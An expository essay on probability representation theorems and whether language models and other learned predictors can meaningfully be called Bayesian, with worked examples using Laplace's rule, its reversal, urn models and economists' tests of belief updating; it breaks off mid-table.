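# Representation theorems and whether coherence constrains learned predictors

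## Sequence predictors, priors and Bayesian updating

A sequence predictor is a rule that takes any finite sequence of items and returns a probability for each item that could come next. The best-known predictors today are large language models, whose items are tokens (words or pieces of words). In an example from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), an effective model given "The Earth revolves around the" assigns a high probability to "sun" and much lower ones to unrelated words. By a theorem of probability theory, any such rule makes the same predictions as a Bayesian reasoner, who starts with a prior (a set of weights over hypotheses) and revises the weights after each item. This is the universal representation of predictors. It holds however the rule came about, and its proof is short because the predictor itself can serve as the only hypothesis.

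The theorem's implications for language models are much less clear. Read literally, it makes every model Bayesian, yet researchers still test whether models are. The central question of *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) is how far language models "perform or approximate Bayesian inference in context". "Bayesian" must have a stronger sense there, because no experiment could find a predictor that lacks a property all predictors share. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the question more generally in *From Drift to Coherence*. A model that learned only to predict one step ahead has no explicit variable for what it might be inferring, and they ask whether one can still be associated with it.

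### Predictors and sequence measures

Binary sequences are enough to show the ideas. Let x be a finite, possibly empty, sequence of zeros and ones. A predictor p assigns to every x a probability p(1 | x) that the next item is 1, and p(0 | x) = 1 − p(1 | x). The definition doesn't require these probabilities to be reasonable. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, mentions a predictor that always returns the same probability and another that returns the relative frequency of ones so far.

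Laplace's rule, from the eighteenth century, is a close relative of the frequency rule. If x has n items, of which n₁ are ones and n₀ are zeros, then

p(1 | x) = (n₁ + 1) / (n + 2).

Putting n₀ in place of n₁ gives the reversed rule, (n₀ + 1) / (n + 2), under which whichever item has been rarer is the more probable one. The first few predictions are these:

| Items so far | Probability of 1, Laplace's rule | Probability of 1, reversed rule |
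|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 110 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| 1101 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) retells Laplace's own example, the sunrise. Suppose the sun has risen every day for five thousand years, or about 1.8 million days. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of roughly one in 1.8 million that it won't rise tomorrow, while the reversed rule gives the same probability that it will.

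The reversed rule is exactly right for some sequences, even though it looks foolish. An urn starts with one black and one white ball. In Pólya's urn, each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour, and the chance of drawing black follows Laplace's rule. If the added ball is of the opposite colour instead, the result is an instance of Friedman's urn, and the chance of black follows the reversed rule. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, explains that the share of black balls in Pólya's urn settles at a value that differs from run to run, while Friedman's additions restore balance. *Friedman vs. Pólya* (2025) proves that the share of each colour still tends to one half even if each step follows Friedman's recipe only with some fixed probability above zero, and Pólya's otherwise.

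Multiplying a predictor's successive probabilities gives the probability of a whole sequence:

P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁).

For 1010, Laplace's rule yields 1/2 · 1/3 · 1/2 · 2/5 = 1/30, and the reversed rule yields 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/2 · 3/5 = 1/10. Multiplying predictions in this way always gives the empty sequence probability 1 and ensures that P(x0) + P(x1) = P(x). By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which Fortini and Petrone (2024) use for this purpose in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, these probabilities determine exactly one probability distribution over infinite sequences, called a sequence measure. The predictions can be recovered from the measure as p(a | x) = P(xa) / P(x) whenever P(x) is above zero. If P(x) is zero, P alone does not determine a prediction after x. With that exception, a predictor and a sequence measure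 describe the same object, and Ryabko points out that a process generating data is also an object of this kind.

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution P gives every event on the list its stated probability. Someone who gives rain tomorrow 0.7 and no rain 0.4 is incoherent and open to a Dutch book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes as a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. A predictor's next-item probabilities cannot be incoherent in this way, because multiplying them as above produces such a P. But when a user asks a language model in words how likely various events are, the numbers in its replies may fit no single distribution. *From Prompts to Posteriors* treats the coherence of these numbers as a precondition for reading them as Bayesian at all.

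### Weights on hypotheses

A hypothesis, in this setting, is a sequence measure that serves as a candidate account of the data. Take hypotheses P₁, P₂, … and a prior, which gives each a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. Their mixture is the weighted average

P(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(x).

Once x has come in, Bayes' rule changes the weights to

wᵢ(x) = wᵢ Pᵢ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼ Pⱼ(x),

and the posterior predictive is the average of the hypotheses' predictions under the new weights:

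p(a | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) Pᵢ(a | x).

Substituting the second formula into the third gives P(xa) / P(x). So revising the weights and then averaging the hypotheses' predictions gives the same number as conditioning the mixture directly.

A two-coin example shows both calculations. Coin A lands 1 with probability 1/4, coin B with probability 3/4, and each has prior weight 1/2, so the first prediction for 1 is 1/2. If the first outcome is 1, we multiply each weight by the probability its coin gave to that outcome, which makes 1/8 for A and 3/8 for B. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives A a weight of 1/4 and B a weight of 3/4. The next prediction for 1 is then 1/4 · 1/4 + 3/4 · 3/4 = 5/8. We can also calculate this directly from the mixture, which gives the sequence 11 a probability of 5/16 and the sequence 1 a probability of 1/2, and the ratio is again 5/8. Philosophers call this kind of updating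 conditionalisation. After learning E and nothing more, one's new probability for any X is one's old probability for X given E.

The hypotheses can also be prediction rules. For example, a mixture might start with half its weight on Laplace's rule and half on the reversed rule. The first item leaves the weights unchanged, because both rules gave it probability 1/2. If the first two items are both 1, the second shifts the weights to 2/3 for Laplace's rule and 1/3 for the reversed rule, and the mixture then gives probability 7/12 to the next item being 1.

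Laplace's rule is itself a posterior predictive. Take every coin bias θ between 0 and 1 as a hypothesis, with a uniform prior, so that an integral replaces the sum:

P(x) = ∫ θ^n₁ (1 − θ)^n₀ dθ = n₁! n₀! / (n + 1)!

Dividing P(x1) by P(x) gives (n₁ + 1) / (n + 2). The same predictor can be described as a counting rule, as draws from Pólya's urn, or as an average over infinitely many coins, and a person can apply the counting rule without ever thinking of coins. The reversed rule depends on the order of the items, so it can't be described in terms of coins, though it has Bayesian descriptions that use other hypotheses.

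Statisticians in this tradition take the prior to describe someone's information, not a physical process. Fortini and Petrone give the example of an urn whose composition is fixed but unknown. The Bayesian formulas look as if someone had picked the composition at random, although nobody did, because the prior expresses what the person drawing the balls knows. Fortini and Petrone therefore read the posterior predictive as a "learning rule". This reading assumes that the prior expresses somebody's information, and for a trained network it is not obvious who or what that would be.

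### Log loss and regret

The usual score for a prediction is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, so an outcome with probability 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and an outcome with probability 1/4 gives a loss of two. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the losses on a sequence x add up to −log P(x). On 1010, Laplace's rule has a total loss of about 4.9 bits and the reversed rule about 3.3. Laplace's rule does better on 1111, with a loss of about 2.3 bits compared with 6.9 for the reversed rule.

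Regret is one predictor's total loss minus a rival's on the same sequence, or log(Q(x) / P(x)) if Q is the rival's measure. Laplace's rule has a regret of 1.6 bits against the reversed rule on 1010 and of −4.6 bits on 1111. Mixtures have a guarantee here that neither rule has alone. The average Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(x) can never be smaller than any one of its terms, so a mixture gives every finite sequence at least the fraction wᵢ of the probability that Pᵢ gives it. This relation is domination, and from it Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives a limit on regret:

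regret against Pᵢ ≤ −log wᵢ.

The half-and-half mixture of the two rules therefore never does more than one bit worse than the better of them, on a sequence of any length. On 1111, the gap is within a tenth of a bit of that limit. The bound depends on the prior weight but not, as Ryabko stresses, on the source of the data.

### How a language model fits the definition

A language model replaces the two symbols 0 and 1 with a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, by the estimate of Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*. The network reads the tokens so far and produces one real number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. An operation known as softmax turns these into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

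p(j | x) = exp(ℓⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ℓₖ),

where ℓⱼ is the logit of token j. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) gives this formula together with the product rule for whole sequences. Exponentials are positive, so every token has some probability, however small, and the trouble with events of probability zero does not arise. A single set of weights (the network's adjustable numbers, unrelated to the weights in a prior) serves for every position in the text.

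Language models do not perfectly match sequence predictors, which must handle sequences of every length. A model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can process at once, which is 4,096 for one version of Meta's LLaMA 2 and up to 128,000 for later models in the series. Texts also end, so *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines a language model as a distribution over finite strings, with a special end symbol among the possible next items. One can close both gaps by convention, letting the end symbol repeat forever and having the model use only the latest tokens once its window is full.

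Such a system learns in two different ways. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to bring the model's distribution over texts closer to that of the training data. Baptista and colleagues formulate this as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of a text and the model's. Only the model's probability depends on the weights, so this amounts to minimising the average log loss on samples of text. LLaMA 3's training data contained about 15 trillion tokens. Each adjustment replaces the old predictor with a new one. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the resulting model is a learned predictor.

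A learned predictor can still adapt to its input. In the standard demonstration of in-context learning, a user gives the model a prompt with several input-output pairs and then a new input, and the model continues the pattern with no change to its weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the term more broadly and includes, for example, learning an unfamiliar language from the prompt.

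In terms of sequence measures, in-context learning is the change in p(· | x) as x varies and P stays fixed, while training replaces one P with another. For a model with fixed weights, the universal representation covers only in-context learning. As the context grows, the model automatically conditionalises its own P on the context, whether or not the training that produced P resembled Bayesian updating. A forecaster who uses Laplace's rule for a year and then switches to the reversed rule has changed predictors rather than conditionalised, unless the switch was part of the rule from the start.

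### Two families of representation theorem

The name "representation theorem" covers results about predictors and results about preferences. De Finetti's theorem, the classic result about predictors, states that if a sequence measure is exchangeable, meaning that it gives the same probability to a sequence and to every reordering of it, then it is a mixture of hypotheses under which the items are independent draws from one distribution. Sterkenburg uses another theorem, about the type of predictor Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which is based on the probability that a universal computer fed random bits prints a given sequence. According to this theorem, predictors of this type are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over a broad class of hypotheses that are computable in a weak sense. These theorems establish more than Ionescu-Tulcea's, which only leads from any predictor to its sequence measure.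 *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) warns that de Finetti's theorem and Ionescu-Tulcea's are not converses.

Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Leonard Savage in 1954 began from a person's preferences among gambles. If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities (numerical values of outcomes) such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Ramsey could then infer a person's degree of belief from their choices. Suppose someone values A at 7, B at 10 and C at 0, and is indifferent between A and a gamble that pays B if X is true and C otherwise. Their probability for X is then 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records an objection to drawing conclusions about rational belief from these theorems. The same preferences also have representations that are not probabilistic, so something further must single out the probabilistic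 one. A predictor doesn't rank gambles, so the theorems don't apply to it without an account of its choices. But a similar objection does apply, because the Bayesian description of a predictor may be only one of many.

People disagree about what, if anything, distinguishes a Bayesian predictor from other predictors. On the deflationary view, nothing does, because every predictor has a Bayesian description. Defenders of exchangeability reply that only some predictors are exchangeable, and that de Finetti's theorem gives those predictors a definite prior over definite hypotheses. Others think a Bayesian description is informative because of which hypotheses it gives prior weight. This is close to what Sterkenburg calls the "Bayesian establishment view", on which rationality requires coherence and conditionalisation, while the prior contains the assumptions about the world. Others treat coherence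 as a standard that systems are under pressure to meet, because failing to meet it puts them at a disadvantage. And some hold that training on log loss produces Bayesian prediction, since the posterior predictive has the lowest expected loss on data from a mixture of sources.

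## The view that every predictor is Bayesian, so the label is empty

On the deflationary view, calling a predictor Bayesian conveys nothing about it, because every predictor is Bayesian. The proof starts from the predictor's sequence measure P. Conditioning P on any x with P(x) > 0 returns the original prediction p(· | x). The proof also needs a prior over hypotheses, and there are two trivial ways to supply one.

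If a prior puts all its weight on P, Bayes' rule multiplies and divides that weight by P(x) for any data x. The weight therefore stays at 1, and the posterior predictive is p.

Alternatively, each hypothesis can be a single infinite sequence ω, to which it gives probability 1. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) calls such hypotheses deterministic. If δ_ω is the measure concentrated on ω, and P itself serves as the prior over the sequences, then

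P(x) = ∫ δ_ω(x) dP(ω).

The term δ_ω(x) is 1 if ω begins with x and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the total prior probability of the sequences that begin with x. Updating this prior means setting the probability of sequences that disagree with the data to zero and rescaling the rest.

The reversed rule, which favours whichever item has been rarer, is a useful case because it has no description in terms of coins. Its prior over fixed sequences, and the corresponding one for Laplace's rule, start like this:

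| Sequences beginning with | Prior, reversed rule | Prior, Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 00 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If the first item is 1, the last two rows are ruled out. Under the reversed rule, the remaining weights are 1/6 and 1/3, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. The 1/3 is the probability the rule gives to a second 1. The same steps give 2/3 for Laplace's rule. A Bayesian who puts all the weight on P also gets these numbers, by conditioning P directly.

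Laplace's rule also has its familiar representation as a uniform prior over coin biases. That makes three Bayesians who make the same predictions but have different hypotheses and learn differently. One never changes a weight. Another learns only by elimination, and never comes to favour one surviving sequence over another. The third becomes more and more confident that the coin's bias is near the observed frequency. There are many more, because any way of dividing the infinite sequences into groups, for instance by their hundredth item, gives a mixture whose weights are the probabilities of the groups and whose hypotheses are P conditional on each group. The predictions give no reason to prefer one of these descriptions to another.

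Ryabko avoids the triviality by defining "Bayesian" relative to a set of hypotheses. A measure is Bayesian for a set C if it is a mixture of the members of C under some prior. Every measure is Bayesian for the set of all measures, so the definition excludes something only when C is smaller. For example, Laplace's rule is Bayesian for the set of coins, but the reversed rule isn't. Even with a smaller C, knowing that a predictor is Bayesian reveals little about whether it succeeds. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009) proves that if any predictor works for every measure in a set, so does some mixture of countably many measures from that set.

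### Histories of probability zero

The proof doesn't cover histories to which the predictor gave probability zero. For example, one rule predicts the relative frequency of ones so far, starting with 1/2. After a single 1, it predicts another 1 with probability 1, so the sequence 10 has probability zero. The rule's measure P puts half its probability on the sequence of all ones and half on the sequence of all zeros. If a 0 does follow the 1, the rule still predicts 1/2 for the next item and, after 101, 2/3, but P doesn't determine these predictions.

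A different rule, which starts at 1/2 and then always expects the latest item to repeat, has the same P. Yet after 10 it gives a 1 no chance, while the frequency rule gives it 1/2. Neither rule violates Bayes' rule, which does not apply here because it requires dividing by P(x), which is zero. Sterkenburg, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Kevin Kelly, says that a predictor derived from such a measure would "go into a coma". The universal representation is therefore complete for predictors that never give an item probability zero, which includes language models with a softmax output. For other predictors, it holds until an item appears that they had given probability zero.

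### Training as a predictor

The theorem can be applied to training, even though training replaces one predictor with another, because the whole training procedure can be treated as a single predictor. Suppose a network receives a stream of items. At each step it outputs probabilities for the next item, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights after that item arrives. If the random seed is fixed, so that the initial weights and all other "random" choices are the same on every run, then the items so far determine the current weights, and the weights determine the next prediction. The procedure is therefore a rule from finite sequences to next-item probabilities, which is all a predictor has to be.

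The smallest example has a single adjustable number, the logit ℓ, and gives a 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^−ℓ). If x is the item that arrives, one step of gradient descent on log loss (with natural logarithms and a step size of 1) changes ℓ to

ℓ + x − p(1),

where p(1) is the probability the network had given to a 1. Starting from ℓ = 0, the first prediction is 0.5. After a 1, ℓ becomes 0.5 and the prediction rises to 0.622. Multiplying these gives P(11) = 0.311 and P(10) = 0.189. Now take a Bayesian whose prior over fixed sequences has those values. On seeing a 1, this Bayesian conditions and arrives at 0.311/0.5, or 0.622. The gradient step and the application of Bayes' rule produce the same number, and they go on doing so for as long as the stream lasts.

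The algorithm must predict each item before learning from it. If it adjusted ℓ to an item before scoring it, a first 1 and a first 0 would each receive 0.622, and the two numbers would add up to more than 1. The algorithm can make repeated passes over the data as long as it uses only items that have already arrived. Any seed works, since each one gives its own predictor.

The P of the procedure differs from the P of the finished model. If we freeze the weights after a million items, the procedure and the frozen model give the same probabilities for the next item, as long as the network has the same context in both cases. After that they diverge, because the procedure keeps changing the weights. The theorem gives a prior for each, so "the network is Bayesian" could refer to either one.

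The theorem also covers some rules that economists have proposed as departures from Bayes' rule. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes Pietro Ortoleva's rule, under which an agent applies Bayes' rule after anticipated events but reconsiders her prior after a sufficiently unlikely one. If she reconsiders according to a fixed rule, her next-item predictions depend only on the history, so a single larger prior gives all of them without being reconsidered.

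### Reconstruction after the fact

In 2001 the economist Max Albert concluded, in Sterkenburg's summary, that Bayesianism is empty in so far as one can reconstruct any conclusion afterwards as the result of a Bayesian inference. Such a reconstruction has even more freedom than the universal representation, which has to match a predictor on every possible history, because a record of someone's forecasts covers only the history that occurred. Suppose a forecaster gave successive probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 that the next item would be 1, and the items were 1, 1 and 0. Any P that agrees with those three numbers along that path will do, whatever it implies about sequences that begin with 0, and such a P exists even if the forecaster chose the numbers at random.

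Sterkenburg uses the argument against the description of machine learning research as gradually approximating Solomonoff induction, which uses a predictor built on a universal computer. That predictor is not computable, so a real system could at best approximate it, for example by capping the number of computation steps. But Solomonoff's definition leaves open which universal computer to use. For any computable prediction method, one can design a universal computer that, within the cap, emulates only a machine corresponding to that method, so the method counts as an approximation. The description would therefore have fitted the field whatever methods it had developed.

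Sterkenburg adds that Albert's observation is "not the right perspective" on the normative question of how to proceed in inference. This seems right, and it limits the claim that the Bayesian label is empty. A prior chosen in advance determines what to predict after every history of positive probability. The label becomes empty when the prior is chosen after the predictions are known. This is usually the case with a trained network, because nobody wrote down its prior beforehand.

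### When the prior is known but the signals are not

Bayes' rule might constrain beliefs more when an observer can see the prior. Economists often study beliefs about a state, such as whether a recession is coming, rather than about the next item. An observer can ask people for their probabilities before and after they receive signals about the state, without knowing how they interpret those signals. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, characterises the beliefs that are consistent with Bayes' rule under some model of the signals, whether or not that model is correct.

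It is enough that the prior contains a "grain" of the average posterior:

prior = ε · (average posterior) + (1 − ε) · (some other distribution),

with ε above zero. This is the relation of domination, applied to beliefs about a state: the prior gives every event at least the fraction ε of the probability that the average posterior gives it. Molavi also has a variant of the condition, based on a partition, that is necessary as well as sufficient.

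An example from an earlier paper of Molavi's, *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (2024), shows how little this demands. A large group of people all start at 1/2 for state H, the alternative being L. After each has received a signal, a quarter of them are at 0.8 and the rest are certain of H. The average belief in H has gone from 0.5 to 0.95. If these people had correct beliefs about how often each signal occurs, Bayes' rule would keep their average posterior equal to their prior. Yet they can all be Bayesians if they share the following joint probabilities for states and signals:

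| | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| State H | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| State L | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

Signal A leads to a posterior of 0.25/0.3125 = 0.8, and signal B leads to certainty. Signal C would have proved L, but it never occurs, although everyone gave it a probability of 0.4375. The rows add up to the observed prior, and every step follows Bayes' rule.

Molavi's assumptions otherwise favour the observer. Everyone has the same prior and reacts to signals in the same way, and the observer sees the whole distribution of posteriors without error. Even so, if there are finitely many states and the prior gives each positive probability, every distribution of posteriors is consistent with Bayes' rule. Molavi concludes that testing Bayesian updating may not be feasible in many environments.

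The condition does exclude some things. Nobody can reach a positive probability for a state that had a prior of zero. A less obvious case requires infinitely many states. Let the state be a whole number k = 0, 1, 2, …, with prior 1/2^(k+1), and suppose that everyone moves to the posterior 1/((k+1)(k+2)), which falls off much more slowly. If people had given the signals that led them there a total probability of q, Bayes' rule would require

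prior(k) ≥ q · posterior(k)

for every k. At k = 20 the posterior is already about 4,500 times the prior, and the ratio grows without limit, so no positive q will do. Posteriors with heavier tails than the prior are the case that Molavi singles out for unbounded state spaces.

More observations make the requirement stricter. Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv, whose result Molavi generalises, assume that people consider possible only the signals that actually occur. The prior must then lie between the posteriors, so the example fails, because its posteriors of 0.8 and 1 are both above its prior of 1/2. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, instead use people's forecasts of their own future beliefs. Someone who expected their belief to end up at either 0.8 or 1 could not hold the probabilities in the table, which include a large chance of ending up at 0.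 Bohren and Hauser find necessary and sufficient conditions for an updating rule and a forecast to come from the same misspecified model, and prove that the model is then unique.

A sequence predictor's probability for each next item, together with the prediction it would make after that item, fixes the distribution of its next prediction. It has no separate forecast of that prediction that could disagree with its behaviour, so this particular check can't detect an inconsistency.

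### Updating that no relabelling makes Bayesian

Some ways of updating cannot be described as Bayesian if "Bayesian" is defined more narrowly. Chauvin (2021), in *Euclidean Properties of Bayesian Updating*, considers a learner whose belief states can be of any kind, and the ways information moves the learner between them. The learner is a Virtual Bayesian if relabelling the belief states, one for one, turns these moves into applications of Bayes' rule. The rule must apply to beliefs about a fixed hidden state, with signals that are independent and identically distributed given that state.

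In Chauvin's example, a woman thinks the risk that her house will flood in the next five years is small. After a month of heavy rain she thinks there is some risk, after half a year with little rain she again thinks it is small, and after a downpour that almost floods the house she thinks the risk is real. She never uses a number, but "small", "some" and "real" can be relabelled as 1%, 3% and 8%. Suppose a month of heavy rain has a probability of 12.67% if the house is going to flood and 4.14% if it isn't. Such a month then multiplies the odds of a flood by about three, which raises 1% to 3%. Suitable probabilities for the other kinds of month reproduce her other changes of mind.

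A man in the same position calls the risk high after any month with rain and low after any month without. No relabelling makes him Bayesian, because if one rainy month shifted weight towards some hidden state, a second would have to shift it further, but the second does not change his belief.

Chauvin proves that a learner is a Virtual Bayesian if and only if six axioms hold. Three are regularity conditions, one of which requires infinitely many belief states. The other three have more substance:

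- The order in which pieces of information arrive makes no difference to the final belief.
- Learners with different beliefs who receive the same information still have different beliefs afterwards.
- Receiving the same piece of information several times never has the same effect as receiving it once.

Bayesians of this kind satisfy the axioms because each signal adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds between two hidden states. Addition doesn't depend on order, can be undone, and keeps changing the total when repeated. The harder half of the proof constructs a Bayesian for any learner who meets the axioms. Lists of pros and cons satisfy them, as do some of the rules game theorists use for learning from rewards. Averaging each new opinion with the old one at fixed weights violates them, because the latest opinion counts for more.

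The universal representation still covers the man who watches the rain. Suppose he gives rain next month a probability of 0.7 after a rainy month and 0.3 after a dry one. These probabilities make him a predictor, and his P is a measure on which wet months tend to follow wet months. Chauvin's Bayesian couldn't use that measure as a hypothesis, because it makes one month depend on the last. Chauvin also treats the belief states as given, so two histories that leave the man with the same belief must count as the same, whereas the universal representation keeps them distinct.

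The one-number network shows the same contrast. After 10 its probability for a 1 is 0.469, and after 01 it is 0.531. If its belief state is ℓ, it violates the axiom about order and is not a Virtual Bayesian, although conditioning on its P describes it perfectly. *Learning with Confidence* (2025) raises the question of whether Bayesian updates on a much larger belief space could capture all learners. They can capture every sequence predictor that gives each item positive probability, if the larger space is the space of whole sequences. Chauvin considers a learner whose belief is the full list of its inputs so far, and finds that only the axiom about order fails. This learner keeps more information than Chauvin's Bayesian, and the universal representation relies on that extra information.

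Relabelling is also permissive in a way that the universal representation is not, because its axioms constrain how beliefs change but not the probability a learner gives to the next signal. A person can apply the reversed rule by counting ones and zeros. Keeping these two counts satisfies the axioms, just as a list of pros and cons does, and each pair of counts can be relabelled as the belief about a coin's bias that someone using Laplace's rule would hold at that point. So the reversed rule qualifies as a Virtual Bayesian learner about a coin, even though its predictions fit no prior over coins.

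### Belief movement and uncertainty

A test for Bayesian updating can also work with stated probabilities alone, if they concern an event that either happens or doesn't. Let π be the current probability of the event and π′ the next one. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by (π′ − π)², added up over time, and uncertainty by π(1 − π). They show that a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In a single step the difference between the two is

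(2π − 1)(π − π′),

and its expectation is zero because a Bayesian's expected next probability is the current one.

Their example is a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the probability that both will be heads. The probability starts at 1/4, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then moves to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, it falls to 0, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, as it should. A person who keeps making large changes without becoming more certain will have too much movement. In Augenblick and Rabin's simple models, overreacting to a signal produces too much movement and underreacting produces too little.

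Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction on average. The running probabilities that an algorithm gives for baseball games moved slightly too little. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, movement was close to uncertainty reduction after they removed rapid changes that looked like noise from trading.

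The test depends on knowing the scale. Swings between 0.01 and 0.99 are very unusual for the probability of an event, but they can be common for the expected value of a quantity that may be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of stated expectations of that kind is highly probable under some process.

The test also assumes that the forecaster has a sound model of the news. Movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average under the forecaster's own probabilities for what will come in, so they are equal across real events only if those probabilities are about right. The forecasters' excess of 20% is therefore evidence against the combination of Bayes' rule and a sound model, and Molavi's result shows how much a wrong model can explain. Passing the test doesn't establish that the combination holds either. The people in Molavi's example pass it, with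 average movement and average uncertainty reduction both at 0.21, although their average belief in H rose to 0.95. They all started at 1/2, where the factor 2π − 1 is zero, and Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test can't detect a violation from that point.

A sequence predictor's P also gives probabilities for distant events, such as a 1 at the hundredth position. If such a probability is recalculated after each item, its expected movement under P equals its expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever P is. On actual data, average movement and average uncertainty reduction may differ, and a large enough difference would be evidence that P is a poor match for the source. Conditioning P on the items seen so far would still describe the predictor exactly.

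## The view that exchangeability gives the representation content

Defenders of exchangeability can accept the deflationary argument and still hold that some predictors have a special Bayesian description. In this description, the hypotheses are coins, and the predictions determine a unique prior over them. For binary sequences, exchangeability means that P(x) depends only on how many ones and zeros x contains. De Finetti's theorem derives the coins and the prior from this symmetry.

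### De Finetti's theorem

A measure P on infinite binary sequences is exchangeable if and only if there is a prior Π over coin biases θ such that

P(x) = ∫ θ^n₁ (1 − θ)^n₀ dΠ(θ)

for every finite x with n₁ ones and n₀ zeros. Only one Π satisfies this. For Laplace's rule it is the uniform prior.

Any mixture of coins is exchangeable, because the right-hand side depends only on the two counts. For the converse, consider the first N items, where N is much larger than the length n of x. If K of them are ones, exchangeability makes every arrangement of the K ones and N − K zeros equally probable. The first n items then behave like balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, K of which are labelled 1. Because N is much larger than n, putting each ball back before drawing the next would make almost no difference, and draws with replacement are tosses of a coin with bias K/N. So P is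 nearly a mixture of coins, weighted by the probabilities of the different values of K/N. As N grows, the error vanishes and the weights converge to Π, which is therefore P's distribution for the long-run frequency of ones.

Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, derive the uniqueness of Π from its moments. If x is a run of k ones, the integral is the average of θ^k under Π, and these averages for all k determine a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Under Laplace's rule, a run of k ones has probability

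1/2 · 2/3 · … · k/(k + 1) = 1/(k + 1),

which is the average of θ^k under the uniform prior. One can thus recover the prior from the predictor alone, by looking up its predictions after 1, 11, 111 and so on. Data from a source do not allow this. As Polson and Zantedeschi point out, even an infinite sequence reveals just one draw from Π.

The representation is unique only among priors over coins. Laplace's rule can also be described in other ways, such as by a prior over fixed sequences, so a defender still needs a reason to prefer the coins. One reason is that the bias is what we can learn from past items about future ones. A long record concentrates the weights near a single value of θ, whereas no finite record singles out one infinite sequence.

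### Two readings of the symmetry

Bruno de Finetti thought the theorem made unknown chances unnecessary. Statisticians spoke of independent events with a "fixed but unknown probability", a definition that de Finetti called "nebulous and unsatisfactory" in a 1937 passage quoted by Sterkenburg. He replaced it with a symmetry in a person's judgements. People who think the order of the tosses is irrelevant will bet as if the coin had an unknown bias, but they need not believe that any such bias exists. The physical symmetry of an object does not oblige them to have these judgements either. In his 1974 preface, quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, de Finetti reversed the classical argument by saying that a symmetry matters to probability, in someone's opinion, if it leads that person to assign equal probabilities. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation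 Theorems, and Subjectivity*, extends this treatment to parameters, priors and likelihoods, since other symmetries lead to mixtures of other familiar distributions. The philosophers Jaakko Hintikka and Richard Braithwaite wanted to use the theorem in a related way, to replace general hypotheses, which a strict empiricist distrusts, with constraints on methods of prediction.

But the theorem equates a class of predictors with a class of mixtures, and one can also start from the mixtures. In *Hypotheses and inductive predictions*, Romeyn (2004) argues that choosing a set of hypotheses means making an assumption about patterns in the data, and that a suitable choice can express any such assumption. One of his two examples leads to Rudolf Carnap's inductive methods, which include Laplace's rule, and the other leads to predictions typical of hasty generalisation. Sterkenburg applies the argument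 to de Finetti's theorem. On this reading, using an exchangeable predictor means assuming that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

When the assumption is false, it can lead to poor predictions. On the alternating sequence 101010…, the predictions of Laplace's rule stay close to 1/2 however long the pattern lasts, because no coin of fixed bias reliably alternates. Sterkenburg's reading is also easier to apply to a trained network, since it requires only the predictions, whereas De Finetti's requires a person whose judgements are exchangeable.

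### Predictors that the theorem excludes

De Finetti's theorem, unlike the universal representation, excludes many predictors. Three items suffice to separate Laplace's rule from the reversed rule:

| Sequence | Laplace's rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/12 | 1/2 · 1/3 · 3/4 = 1/8 |
| 101 | 1/2 · 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/12 | 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/6 |
| 011 | 1/2 · 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/12 | 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/6 |

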